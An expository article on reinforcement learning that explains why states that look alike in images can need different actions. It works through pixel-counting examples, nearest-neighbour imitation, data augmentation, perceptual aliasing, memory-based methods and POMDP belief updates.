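# Visual and behavioural similarity in reinforcement learning: why states that look alike can need different actions

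## How two states can look alike and need different actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Many agents act from images, such as the frames of a video game or the view from a robot's camera. These agents seldom see exactly the same image twice, so an agent can use what it has learned only if it treats a new situation as similar to an earlier one. Researchers have proposed several ways to decide which situations count as alike. The most obvious is to compare how they look, which works much of the time because situations that look alike usually call for the same action. This fails when two frames are almost identical but need opposite actions, or when they have no lit pixels in common but need the same action.

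### The basic terms

Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual vocabulary. The state, s, is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including which actions will earn a reward. The agent may not receive all of it. It receives an observation, o = O(s), such as one video frame, where O is the observation function. The agent then chooses an action, a, and gets a numerical reward, R(s, a). The environment moves to a next state, s′, with probability P(s′ | s, a).

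The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less later rewards count. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing an action from what the agent observes. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected sum.

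An encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an observation into a list of numbers, called its representation and written φ(o). A distance measures how alike two observations or states are. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between matching entries of two lists, while the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. Both can be applied to raw pixels or to representations. Many distances between states are pseudometrics, which Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, define as metrics that allow two distinct states to be at distance zero. This is often deliberate, because two states that differ only in irrelevant ways should be interchangeable.

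Visual similarity is how much two observations look alike, whether we measure it on pixels, with an image encoder or by asking people. Behavioural similarity is how closely two states match in what the agent should do or in what happens afterwards.

### Four kinds of pair

In most machine learning, inputs that lie close together tend to share a label. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, pointed out that neighbouring states in control problems often need different rules for choosing actions, and that in many cases the best policy is not a smooth function of the state.

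Looks can mislead in two ways when we judge whether two states need the same action. *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes both, and presents a program that explains an agent's choices by comparing its present situation with stored examples. The agent sometimes took different actions in states that looked much the same, as at flip points, where its action differs from the one it took a step earlier. It also took the same action in some states that looked nothing alike. In the video game Super Mario, for example, a green pipe and a hole in the ground are both reasons to jump.

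All four combinations occur in a game whose pixels can be counted by hand. Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen (2018) designed the original in *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization*, and the version below keeps their picture but simplifies their rules. The frame is a black square of 60 by 60 pixels, with a white floor line one pixel thick across its full width. A grey agent, 5 pixels wide and 10 high, stands on the floor, with a white obstacle, 9 wide and 10 high, to its right. The floor, agent and obstacle light 60 + 50 + 90 = 200 of the 3,600 pixels.

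The agent can run or jump. Jumping is right at one particular distance from the obstacle, and running is right everywhere else. The right action earns a reward of 1 and advances the attempt by one step, while the wrong action earns 0 and ends the attempt. Every level has the same number of steps, and levels differ only in the obstacle's position and the floor's height. With k steps left, the value of a state under the optimal policy is therefore 1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ in every level. For ten steps and γ = 0.99, this is about 9.56.

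The frame in which the agent must jump differs from the frame one column earlier, in which it must run, by 20 pixels, or about 0.6% of the picture. From the earlier frame to the later one, ten pixels along the agent's back edge change from grey to black, and ten along its front edge change from black to grey.

Raising the whole scene in the jump frame by 12 rows changes 400 pixels. The floor, agent and obstacle together occupy only 11 rows, so the raised scene does not overlap the old one, and 200 lit pixels go dark while 200 dark ones light up. Yet the agent is exactly as far from the obstacle as before, and the right action is still to jump. By pixel count, the jump frame is therefore twenty times closer to a state in which jumping is fatal than to a state in which jumping is correct. The fatal state is still closer when brightness is taken into account. With black as 0, grey as 0.5 and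 white as 1, the L1 distances are 10 to the fatal state and 350 to the raised one, and the L2 distances are about 2.2 and 18.

| | Same right action | Different right action |
|---|---|---|
| Look alike | Two neighbouring frames far from the obstacle, both "run": 20 pixels differ | The jump frame and the frame one column earlier: 20 pixels differ |
| Look different | The jump frame and the same scene 12 rows higher: 400 pixels differ | The jump frame and the frame one column earlier, raised 12 rows: 400 pixels differ |

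The pixel count is the same within each row of the table, so for these pairs it can't be used to tell whether the actions agree. Visual similarity is still useful in this game. Within a level, most neighbouring frames both require running, so a policy that copied the action from the most similar frame would usually be right. Neighbouring frames need different actions only on either side of the single jump, but a policy that gets the jump wrong fails the level.

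The original game shows how much the misleading pairs hurt a trained agent's performance. Its rules are slightly different. The agent earns 1 for every pixel it moves to the right, even in the air, and a jump follows an arc 15 pixels high during which actions have no effect. Tachet des Combes and colleagues varied obstacle position and floor height to make 1,271 levels, trained an agent on 6 of them and tested it on the other 1,265. The agent solved all 6 training levels but only 36 of the test levels. They explain that an agent can solve a handful of levels either by working out its distance to the obstacle and jumping at the right value, or by recognising each level from the obstacle's position and memorising where on the screen to jump. Both methods solve the training levels, but only the distance rule also works on new ones.

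They then tried data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images so that the network learns to ignore the alteration. They placed the game screen at a random position inside a larger black one. The best augmented agent solved 1,263 of the 1,265 unseen levels, but this result depended on the researchers' own knowledge of the game. They knew that only the relative distance mattered, so they chose an alteration that left it unchanged.

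### When the deciding detail is visible but small

Look-alike states can need different actions because the detail that decides between them takes up very little of the image. The 20 pixels in the jumping game are one case. In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) give a traffic light and a distant pedestrian as examples from driving. They studied world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions, so that an agent can train on the predictions. They compared their model, DIAMOND, with an earlier one, IRIS, which compresses each frame into discrete symbols. In sequences that IRIS generated for the Atari game Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward in one frame and back into an enemy in the next. Only a few pixels changed, but an agent should chase rewards and avoid enemies.

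DIAMOND did not make this error, and the agent trained in it scored 3,698.5 at Asterix, against 853.6 for IRIS. The two agents were otherwise similar, so Alonso and colleagues think the improvement likely came from the world model. That seems fair for Asterix, but sharper detail does not lead to higher scores in every game. At Demon Attack, IRIS scored 2,034.4 and DIAMOND 288.1. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026), a later study of world models, also notes that visual fidelity can diverge from success at the task.

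Recent systems still have trouble with small objects. *StarWM* (2026), a world model, selects where to attend using an 8 by 8 grid over the image. One test shrank the simulated body that the agent controls to a quarter of its usual pixel area. The agent still learned about as well with clean images, but it performed worse in a harder visual setting, where the grid was too coarse to locate the body precisely.

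In all these cases, the image contains the information needed to choose the right action, but the similarity measure doesn't give it enough weight. Ordinary pixel distance weights every pixel equally, so a large patch of irrelevant background easily outweighs a small patch that matters. A different measure can fix this without any new input. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) does so for a model that reconstructs camera images for a controller. Most of each image is background that doesn't affect the controller, so the training method gives more weight to errors in the pixels that do. It also adds a penalty when the reconstructed image would lead the controller to a different action.

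Fixed weights on pixels would not be enough for the jumping game, because the agent and the obstacle move about. But a measure can compute the gap between them, in columns, and compare gaps instead of pixels. The jump frame and its raised copy are then at distance 0, and the jump frame and its predecessor at distance 1, which is the order we want. (This is a pseudometric, since the raised copy is a distinct state.)

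But no such measure is right for every task. Agarwal and colleagues made a version of the jumping game in which the agent must jump over a red obstacle but strike a green one. Comparing gaps alone would merge states that need different actions. An augmentation that randomises colours would do the same, because it trains the network to ignore colour. When they tried one, the agent performed worse on unseen levels with red obstacles.

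### When the deciding fact is missing from the image

Sometimes no similarity measure helps, because the image lacks the information needed to choose the right action. Suppose that states s₁ and s₂ need opposite actions but produce the same observation, so that O(s₁) = O(s₂). Any encoder then gives them the same representation, and any distance between the two observations is zero. A policy that acts on the observation alone must choose each action with the same probability in both states. If the two states come up equally often, such a policy will be right at most half the time, however large the network and however long it trains. To do better, the agent needs more information than the current observation.

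The right action may depend on something in the past that the current observation doesn't show. In general, perceptual aliasing means that different states produce the same, or nearly the same, observation. *UniMem* (Osterberg, Wang and Schwager, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for near-identical observations that require different actions because of what happened before. Its simplest example is a robot arm that moves out and then back along the same path. At any point on the path, the camera image and the arm's position are the same in both directions, but the correct movements are opposite. *Towards Predictive, Aligned, and Scalable Robot Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot pouring clear water, where the frames before and after pouring look alike.

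Osterberg and colleagues tested a simulated arm that had to pick up a box and put it down once. The model with memory succeeded in every attempt, and the model without memory succeeded in 52% of them. The 52% is close to the one-half in the argument above, but this may be partly coincidence because a single attempt involves many decisions.

Exact matches are rare with real cameras, and near matches are harder to classify. In *IntentVLA*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) built AliasBench, a set of 12 simulated robot tasks with moments that look nearly identical but need different continuations. For example, a gripper holding a slice of bread may be on its way to the skillet or back to the plate. They encoded the frames from these moments with a modern image encoder and found each frame's five nearest neighbours. On average, 49.7% of the neighbours needed a different next step. A second encoder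 had the same problem, with 51.3%.

A policy that acted on single frames succeeded in only 9.0% of attempts, while one that also received recent frames succeeded in 45.8%. This suggests that the useful evidence was mostly in the history, though the test cannot rule out that a faint trace in the image also distinguishes the two cases and the measure missed it. These tasks are ambiguous by design, so the figures do not indicate how common the problem is in ordinary robot work.

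The missing fact may also be the goal. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) studied cars that learn to drive by copying human drivers. As a car approaches an intersection, the camera image does not determine whether it should turn left, turn right or go straight, because that depends on where the passenger wants to go. In their words, the mapping from image to control command is "no longer a function". They solved this by adding a command, such as "turn right at the next intersection", as an input.

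*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from three robot models that act on camera images and a written instruction. In one group of tasks, LIBERO-Goal, the scene stays fixed and mainly the instruction varies. The models succeeded in 95.8% to 98.0% of attempts with instructions and 3.4% to 10.2% without them. Part of that drop may only show that models trained with instructions falter without them. But for at least one of the three, OpenVLA-OFT, the instruction mattered where the image could not replace it. Removing instructions lowered that model's success rate from 97.9% to 10.0% on LIBERO-Goal, but only from 98.4% to 98.2% on another group of tasks, where the objects in view largely reveal what to do.

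Whether a fact is missing depends on what the agent receives, so the same fact can be missing from one agent's observations and present in another's. Agents that play Atari games often receive the last few frames together as one observation, which Echchahed and Castro call frame stacking. Unlike a single frame, the stacked frames show which way a ball is moving. A game can also show past events on the screen. In Seaquest, for example, a few pixels record whether the player's submarine has collected a diver. An agent that overlooks those pixels receives the information it needs but measures similarity poorly.

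## The case for judging states by their appearance

Frames that are close in time tend to look alike and to need the same action, so the failures described so far are exceptions. If a level of the simplified jumping game lasts 30 frames, with the jump somewhere in the middle, both frames need the same action in 27 of the 29 neighbouring pairs, or 93%.

Appearance is also easy to measure. An agent must act, often many thousands of times, before it can compare states by their rewards, and someone must record the right action before states can be compared by it. Comparing images requires neither step, and the encoder can be trained on images from outside the task. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) lists several encoders that robotics researchers often use. One of them, DINOv2, was trained on about 142 million unlabelled images, and another, R3M,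 on more than 100 million frames, including first-person video.

People can also check visual similarity for themselves by looking at the two frames. This matters for explanation programs such as ProtoX.

### Copying the actions of similar frames

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021) introduced VINN (Visual Imitation through Nearest Neighbors), a robot controller that relies almost entirely on appearance. VINN uses imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, since it learns from recorded demonstrations instead of rewards, but it also needs a way to determine which situations to treat as alike.

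Pari and colleagues first trained an encoder. They started with a standard image network that had already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They then trained it further on the demonstration frames with BYOL, a self-supervised method that uses neither labels nor the demonstrator's actions. BYOL makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. It trains the network so that its representation of one copy matches the representation of the other computed by a second, slowly changing version of the same network.

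VINN then stores the representation of every demonstration frame together with the action that the demonstrator took there. When the robot has to act, VINN encodes the current image and finds the k stored frames at the smallest L2 distances, d₁ to dₖ. If the actions in those frames were a₁ to aₖ, the robot's action is

â = w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ, where wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ) / (exp(−d₁) + … + exp(−dₖ)).

The weights add up to 1, and closer frames get more weight. Suppose the three nearest frames lie at distances 0.5, 1 and 2, and the demonstrator moved the gripper 2 cm right, 1 cm right and 1 cm left in them. The weights are about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, so the robot moves its gripper about 1.3 cm right.

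Pari and colleagues acknowledge the method's assumption that "a similar observation must result in a similar action". The method also assumes that an average of good actions is itself good. This assumption fails if one demonstrator went left around an obstacle and another went right, because the average goes straight into it.

The researchers tested VINN on recordings of pushing, stacking and door opening, and then on a real robot opening cabinet doors, using 71 demonstrations. In 30 trials on three cabinets from the demonstrations, VINN opened the door 80% of the time. A policy network trained on top of the same encoder succeeded 53.3% of the time, and a network trained end to end, from images to actions, never succeeded. The researchers then covered parts of one cabinet and ran ten trials for each change. With the signs and handle covered, VINN succeeded in 70% of trials and the policy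 network in 10%. When they also covered both storage bins, which left no visual landmarks, neither method succeeded in any trial.

The results depended heavily on the encoder. Nearest-neighbour lookup with the ImageNet network, without the BYOL stage, never opened a door, although its average error on the recorded door-opening data was only slightly higher than VINN's (0.098 against 0.092). On the pushing data, VINN's error of 0.243 was worse than the 0.212 of a policy that ignored the image and replayed the average action for each time step. Another self-supervised encoder reduced the error to 0.150. The distance formula may matter less. In a simulated pushing task, *Geometry-aware Policy Imitation* (2025) reports an average return of about 0.88 from choosing demonstrations by the angle between representations, and 0.85 from using the L2 distance.

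### How well lookup works now

Lookup of this kind now comes close to much larger trained models on a standard test. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, applied it to 40 simulated robot tasks from LIBERO, the benchmark that includes LIBERO-Goal. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a network that acts on images and written instructions, and kNN stands for k nearest neighbours.) Their simplest version used a small ImageNet encoder, with no further training, to find the eight most similar frames in demonstrations of the instructed task. It averaged the short action sequences that followed those frames, and succeeded in 88.7% of attempts. A fuller version, which also compared the robot's position, the instruction, the time and recent frames, reached 91.7%. The best of the nine trained models tested, π0.5, reached 97.7%.

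Grachev and colleagues also measured how far VINN's assumption holds. For a new frame, they took the average squared difference between the actions that followed it and those that followed its eight nearest neighbours. They divided this by the same average over all stored frames from the task, and subtracted the result from 1. A score of 1 means the neighbours' actions match exactly, and 0 means they match no better than those of typical frames from the task. All but one of the encoders scored between 0.76 and 0.88, so on LIBERO, frames that an encoder places close together tend to need similar actions.

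An encoder was still necessary. When Grachev and colleagues replaced its output with raw pixels from images shrunk to 16 by 16, the fuller version's success rate fell from 91.7% to 57.2%, and to zero on a group of tasks set in the same scene of several small objects. Keeping only a tenth of the demonstrations reduced success to 77.4%. Grachev and colleagues caution that LIBERO's dense demonstrations may favour lookup, and that lookup cannot produce behaviour beyond what is in its memory.

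Lookup does much worse when demonstrations are scarce. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave each method a single demonstration of a new task. VINN succeeded in 25.7% of attempts on LIBERO and 39.1% on Meta-World, another set of simulated robot tasks. Their own method, which passes features from a frozen image encoder and the robot's position to a general-purpose predictor for tables of numbers, succeeded in 62.7% and 49.3% respectively. Replacing the predictor with nearest-neighbour lookup on the same inputs lowered success on both benchmarks. The features therefore contained useful information that the distance between them did not capture.

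Lookup can fail on precise tasks even when it doesn't depend on an image encoder. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) tested VINN's lookup rule with state measurements instead of images on Tool-Hang, a simulated task that requires precise movements, and the rule succeeded only 12% of the time. *RE4* (2026) keeps the lookup but matches situations by an object's estimated position and orientation, then transforms the retrieved demonstration to fit the new situation.

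### What pretrained encoders leave out

Most current robot policies feed a pretrained encoder's output into a trained network instead of using it for lookup. *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 frozen encoders by pairing each with the same kind of policy network. Success rates ranged from 11.4% to 35.4% on kitchen tasks for a humanoid robot, and from 12.3% to 53.7% on tabletop tasks for two robot arms.

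These encoders divide an image into small patches and produce a representation for each one. When Liang and colleagues averaged these representations into one, the success rate with DINOv2 on the kitchen tasks fell from 32.3% to 9.9%. They suggest that the average may keep enough information to identify the scene but lose the local details needed to act.

Training the encoder further on the task improved results for all ten combinations of encoder and benchmark that Liang and colleagues tried, by 1.1 to 26.1 percentage points. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* that their small policy succeeded in 77.2% of attempts on LIBERO with the DINOv2 encoder frozen, and 97.0% when they trained the encoder along with the rest of the policy. The frozen version did no better than a policy whose encoder started from random values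 and learned only from the task (78.1%).

The simple lookup of Grachev and colleagues reached 88.7% on the same benchmark with a frozen encoder, so frozen encoders can do better than 77.2%. But the improvement from further training weakens the case for appearance alone, because that training uses the demonstrators' actions and the resulting encoder no longer groups images only by how they look. Chen and colleagues found that the further-trained encoder placed frames from similar stages of a task closer together than the frozen one did.

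### What data augmentation assumes

The choice of data augmentation also affects which images count as alike. A random crop or shift moves the picture slightly within the frame. In *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use two stronger alterations. Random convolution passes the image through a filter with random weights, which changes its textures but keeps the overall shapes. Random overlay blends the image with an unrelated photograph.

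*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), which introduced a method called DrQ, states the underlying assumption formally. Let Q(s, a) be the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. An alteration f is "optimality invariant" if

Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a)

for every state, every action and every setting ν of the alteration, such as the size of a shift. If this holds, each altered copy is a free training example, because its correct values are already known.

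The assumption can also merge states that should stay separate. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a policy as invariant to an alteration if it gives the same action probabilities before and after it. Suppose that one alteration, f, turns image o₁ into some third image, and another, f′, turns o₂ into that same image. A policy that is invariant to both must then treat o₁ and o₂ alike:

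π(a | o₁) = π(a | f(o₁)) = π(a | f′(o₂)) = π(a | o₂).

This is harmless if the two images differ only in background, but not if they show the red and green obstacles that need opposite actions. *rQdia* (2025) gives the example of an agent that earns rewards for moving right. Rotating the image may change which action earns the reward. VINN's encoder was trained under similar assumptions, using random crops, colour changes and conversion to grey. Even an encoder trained without rewards or actions therefore reflects someone's view of which visible differences matter.

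Small shifts are now routine in learning control from images. *V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined data augmentation with an improved network design and matched or beat leading methods across 29 simulated tasks. But the improvement came from the network, and the tests did not change how the scenes looked.

Wang and colleagues tested changed scenes on five simulated tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000. DrQ averaged about 603 when they randomised the colours and 129 when they replaced the background with the hardest videos. In the same two tests, PIE-G, which uses an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, averaged about 896 and 680, and their own method, T2RD, averaged about 924 and 703. T2RD combines random convolution and overlay with training to predict what happens after each action, so its results do not come from appearance alone.

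Too much augmentation can hurt performance. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on clean images and tested them under seven kinds of visual change, including new lighting and camera positions. Its method applies only small shifts to half of each training batch and adds random overlay to the other half. The method averaged 777.6 on one set of tasks, against 752.0 for the best earlier method. Agents trained with overlay on the whole batch achieved only 48% of the *VIGOR* method's performance.

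### When the background predicts reward

An agent can also learn to rely on parts of the image that have nothing to do with the right action. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found this in agents trained on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the reward depends on how far right the character moves. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the agent highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds. Both change as the character advances, so in the training levels they indicate its progress.

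The researchers then showed an agent only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, and it still reached the target reward on the training levels. When they blacked out only the scoreboard during training, average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another.

Song and colleagues model the observation in level θ as h(f(s), g_θ(s)), where f(s) contains features that mean the same thing in every level, g_θ(s) contains features specific to the level, and h combines them. In a linear version with one training level, the agent can work out the right action from f, g or any mixture of the two. All of these policies do equally well in training, but only the one that ignores g is reliable in a new level. They also prove, for a one-step version of the problem, that ordinary gradient training does not remove the dependence on g.

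This is a problem for visual similarity because a single image does not show that the clouds matter less than the character. Learning from rewards did not solve the problem for these agents either, because the clouds were correlated with reward in the training levels. Blacking out the scoreboard helped, but someone had to know that the scoreboard did not matter.

### When appearance is enough

Appearance is a good guide when the right action changes slowly as the image changes. For VINN's rule, we can make this precise. Let π\*(o) be the right action for observation o, and let d(o, o′) be the distance between two observations. Suppose that there is a number L such that, for every pair of observations,

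|π\*(o) − π\*(o′)| ≤ L · d(o, o′).

If the demonstrators always acted correctly, the action copied from a neighbour at distance dᵢ is wrong by at most L · dᵢ. VINN takes a weighted average of these actions, so its error is at most L times the distance to the farthest neighbour it uses. Appearance is enough if this bound is smaller than the error the task can tolerate. More demonstrations help by bringing the neighbours closer, but a precise task such as Tool-Hang tolerates less error.

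The jumping game shows how the guarantee can fail. We can write "run" as 0 and "jump" as 1, and measure distance by the number of differing pixels. The jump frame and the frame before it need different actions and differ by 20 pixels, so L must be at least 1/20. If the agent sees the jump frame raised by 12 rows, and its nearest stored neighbour is the original jump frame, 400 pixels away, the formula allows an error of at least 20. That bound guarantees nothing, because the two actions differ by only 1. If we instead measure distance by the gap to the obstacle, the raised frame is at distance 0 from the original, and the copied action is certain to be right.

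No value of L will do, however, if two states produce the same image but need different actions.

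## When the deciding fact lies in the past or in the goal

On one view, look-alike states cause trouble mainly because the image leaves out a fact the agent needs, such as what just happened or what someone has asked it to do. A better measure of distance between frames would not provide that fact.

The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the present state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, so knowing earlier states does not improve the prediction. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives only an observation o, which state s produces with probability O(o | s). Observations may lack the Markov property even though states have it. Two identical frames can have different futures, and the frames or actions before them may indicate which future is coming.

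### What one hidden fact can cost

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) uses just two states to show how much reward an agent can lose when states look identical. We can call the states A and B, and treat the agent's two actions as pressing a red button or a blue one. Red is correct in A and blue in B. A correct press earns +1 and moves the agent to the other state, while a wrong press earns −1 and leaves it where it is. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

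An agent that knows its state always presses the correct button and earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that acts on the image alone has to use the same rule in both states. Suppose it always presses red. If it starts in A, it earns 1, moves to B and then presses the wrong button forever, for a total of 1 − 9 = −8. If it starts in B, it never leaves and earns −10.

Flipping a coin does better, because the expected reward at every step is 0, and so is the total. We can check whether some other mixture would improve on this. If the agent presses red with probability p, the values of the two states satisfy

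V(A) = p(1 + γV(B)) + (1 − p)(−1 + γV(A)),

V(B) = (1 − p)(1 + γV(A)) + p(−1 + γV(B)).

Solving these and averaging over the two starting states gives −γ(2p − 1)² / (1 − γ), or −9(2p − 1)² when γ = 0.9. The average is 0 for a fair coin (p = 1/2) and negative otherwise. So if an agent is equally likely to start in either state, no fixed rule that uses only the image can do better than a fair coin flip.

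Singh and colleagues used rewards of R and −R instead of 1 and −1, so the gap in reward between an agent that knows the state and one that doesn't grows without limit as R grows. They proposed that agents without memory should learn policies that choose actions at random, and Williams and Singh later tested the idea in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that policies without memory can do fairly well in many partially observable tasks, though finding the best one is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on all large problems.

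In *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, McCallum (1995) pointed out that an agent that chooses actions at random in look-alike states would wander if there were many of them, and that a wrong action may be dangerous.

In the two-button problem, the agent can avoid all this by remembering which button it pressed last. A correct press moves it to the other state and a wrong press leaves it where it was, but in both cases it next needs the button it did not just press. It should therefore alternate, which earns 10 if the first press is correct and −1 + 9 = 8 if it is wrong. A stack of recent frames would not help, because all the frames are identical.

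### Look-alikes that need the same action

Whitehead and Ballard (1991) introduced the term "perceptual aliasing" in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*. They found that states that look alike can disrupt learning even when the same action is correct in both.

One example has seven states in a row, numbered 0 to 6, followed by a goal. The only reward is 5,000 for entering the goal, so the agent should always move right. The agent can't tell state 2 from state 5, though with a discount factor of 0.8 their true values are 2,048 and 4,000.

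The agent learns by Q-learning, which estimates the value of an action from the reward it brings and the estimated value of the next state. Suppose that the agent starts with the correct policy and passes through states 2 and 5 equally often. It keeps one estimate, V, for both. Half the time the next state is 3, and half the time it is 6, whose value is 5,000. State 3 is two steps before state 5, so its own estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 × V. The shared estimate then settles where

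V = ½ × 0.8 × 0.64V + ½ × 0.8 × 5,000,

which gives about 2,688. The estimate for state 4 is 0.8V, or about 2,150. To an agent in state 3, stepping back to state 2 now looks better than stepping forward to state 4, although state 4 is closer to the goal. Once the agent begins to step back, it rarely reaches state 5, so the shared estimate falls and moving forward looks better again. Whitehead and Ballard found that the policy kept changing in this way and never settled.

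They concluded that several states can safely share one description only if the same action is best in all of them and has the same value in each. The equal-value condition applies to agents that learn by estimating values, but not to a robot that simply copies demonstrated actions.

Their own remedy was to let the agent look at the scene several times before acting. Their simulated robot had to pick up the green block from a pile of four. It received detailed information about only two marked places at a time, so with its attention on a blue block it could not tell how many blocks lay on top of the green one. Before each physical action, the robot moved its attention four times and collected up to five descriptions of the scene. It acted on the description with the highest estimated reward. If that estimate proved too high, the robot reset it to zero.

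This works because when good and bad states share a description, its value is an average, which is too high for the bad states. If a description covers only states of equal value, its value eventually stops being too high, provided that the world is deterministic. After 1,000 piles, the robot failed less than 5% of the time and took about 25% more steps than necessary.

The method needs at least one adequate view of every situation, and it has no memory. Whitehead and Ballard give the example of a bus driver who hears the exit bell and has to remember it until the next stop, because looking around won't reveal that it rang.

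### Choosing how much of the past to keep

The simplest form of memory is a fixed window, such as the stacked frames that Atari agents receive. The designer has to choose its length in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short Term Memory* points out that an agent can't use a fact that falls outside the window. A window that is too long is also a problem, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with its length.

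Researchers in the 1990s therefore looked for ways to let the agent work out what to remember. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, Chrisman (1992) had the agent learn a predictive model of its surroundings alongside its policy. The agent uses the model to keep track of things out of view, such as a battery charger behind a robot that sees only forwards. The model is probabilistic, so it can cope with unreliable sensors and actions. The agent has to discover which distinctions to include in it.

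A model of everything the agent can't observe may contain far more than the task needs. In *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (1993), McCallum split one internal state into two only if the split helped the agent predict its future reward. A robot using this method would remember which way it came only where that affects the reward it can get.

Both methods needed a lot of experience, so McCallum next tried something much closer to the lookup used by VINN, the robot controller that copies actions from similar frames. His Nearest Sequence Memory also looks for nearest neighbours, but it compares histories instead of single observations. The agent records its action, observation and reward at every step. The closeness of two moments i and j is the number of steps before them that match:

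n(i, j) = 1 + n(i − 1, j − 1) if the records just before i and j are the same, and 0 otherwise.

For each possible action, the agent finds the k moments with the longest matches and averages their estimates of future reward. It then takes the action with the highest average. In the two-button problem, the agent is always in state B after "red, +1", so a match of one step is enough to distinguish states that look identical.

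McCallum compared Nearest Sequence Memory with Chrisman's method on Chrisman's own test, a simulated spacecraft docking with sensors that were in some cases wrong 30% of the time. Nearest Sequence Memory learned a good but not quite optimal policy in under 1,000 steps, while Chrisman's method took almost 8,000. Nearest Sequence Memory requires exact matches between observations, which rarely occur with real cameras. McCallum suggested measuring distances between observations instead, but that would bring back the problem of visual similarity at every step of the history.

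Match length also can't distinguish differences in the past that matter from those that don't. U-Tree, a later program described in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (McCallum, 1996), addresses this by growing a decision tree. Each branch tests one feature of one observation, either the current one or one from a certain number of steps ago. The agent keeps a branch only if a statistical test finds that future rewards differ between its two sides, so the tree can leave out details that are visible now and include details from the past.

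He tried U-Tree on simulated motorway driving, where the agent had to steer between faster and slower lorries and could look in only one direction at a time. The sensors could give more than 2,500 different readings, and in some places the agent had to remember three steps. A fixed window of three readings would have about 15.6 billion (2,500³) possible contents. U-Tree needed 143 internal states and drove better than a policy an expert had spent two hours writing by hand.

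Recurrent networks leave the choice of what to keep to training. Such a network carries a list of numbers, h, from one step to the next and updates it with each new observation and the previous action:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁).

The policy acts on the hidden state hₜ instead of the single frame, and old information doesn't drop out at a fixed point. *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short Term Memory* argues for a recurrent network partly because McCallum's growing memories lengthen one step at a time, so they have trouble finding a useful event in the distant past if nothing more recent helps. But recurrent networks can learn slowly. In McCallum's comparison on a simulated robot that had to fetch two cups, an early recurrent method needed about 100 trials to match what Nearest Sequence Memory achieved in about 15.

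### Beliefs over hidden states

A belief is a list of probabilities, one for each state the agent might be in. It summarises the history of observations and actions, and an agent that knows how its environment works needs nothing else from the past. Two histories that lead to the same belief are interchangeable, however different their frames were.

Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, give the usual rule for updating a belief b after the agent takes action a and observes o:

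b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N.

The sum runs over all the states the agent might have been in and gives the predicted probability that the agent is now in s′. The rule then multiplies this probability by how likely the observation is in s′. N makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the two-button problem, the agent begins with a belief of ½ in each state. Pressing red moves it from A to B or keeps it in B, so after one red press its belief in B is 1, even though the image gives it no information. From then on it can press the correct button every time. The first press contributes 0 to its expected total, and the rest contribute 9.

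Beliefs can also combine weak visual evidence from several images. Schäfers and colleagues give the example of a car at an intersection that has to identify the colour of a traffic light in bad weather. Suppose that the car's belief initially gives red and green equal probability, and that the light does not change between images. If a blurred image is four times as likely when the light is green as when it is red, the belief in green rises to 0.8. A second, independent image of the same strength raises it to 16/17, or about 0.94.

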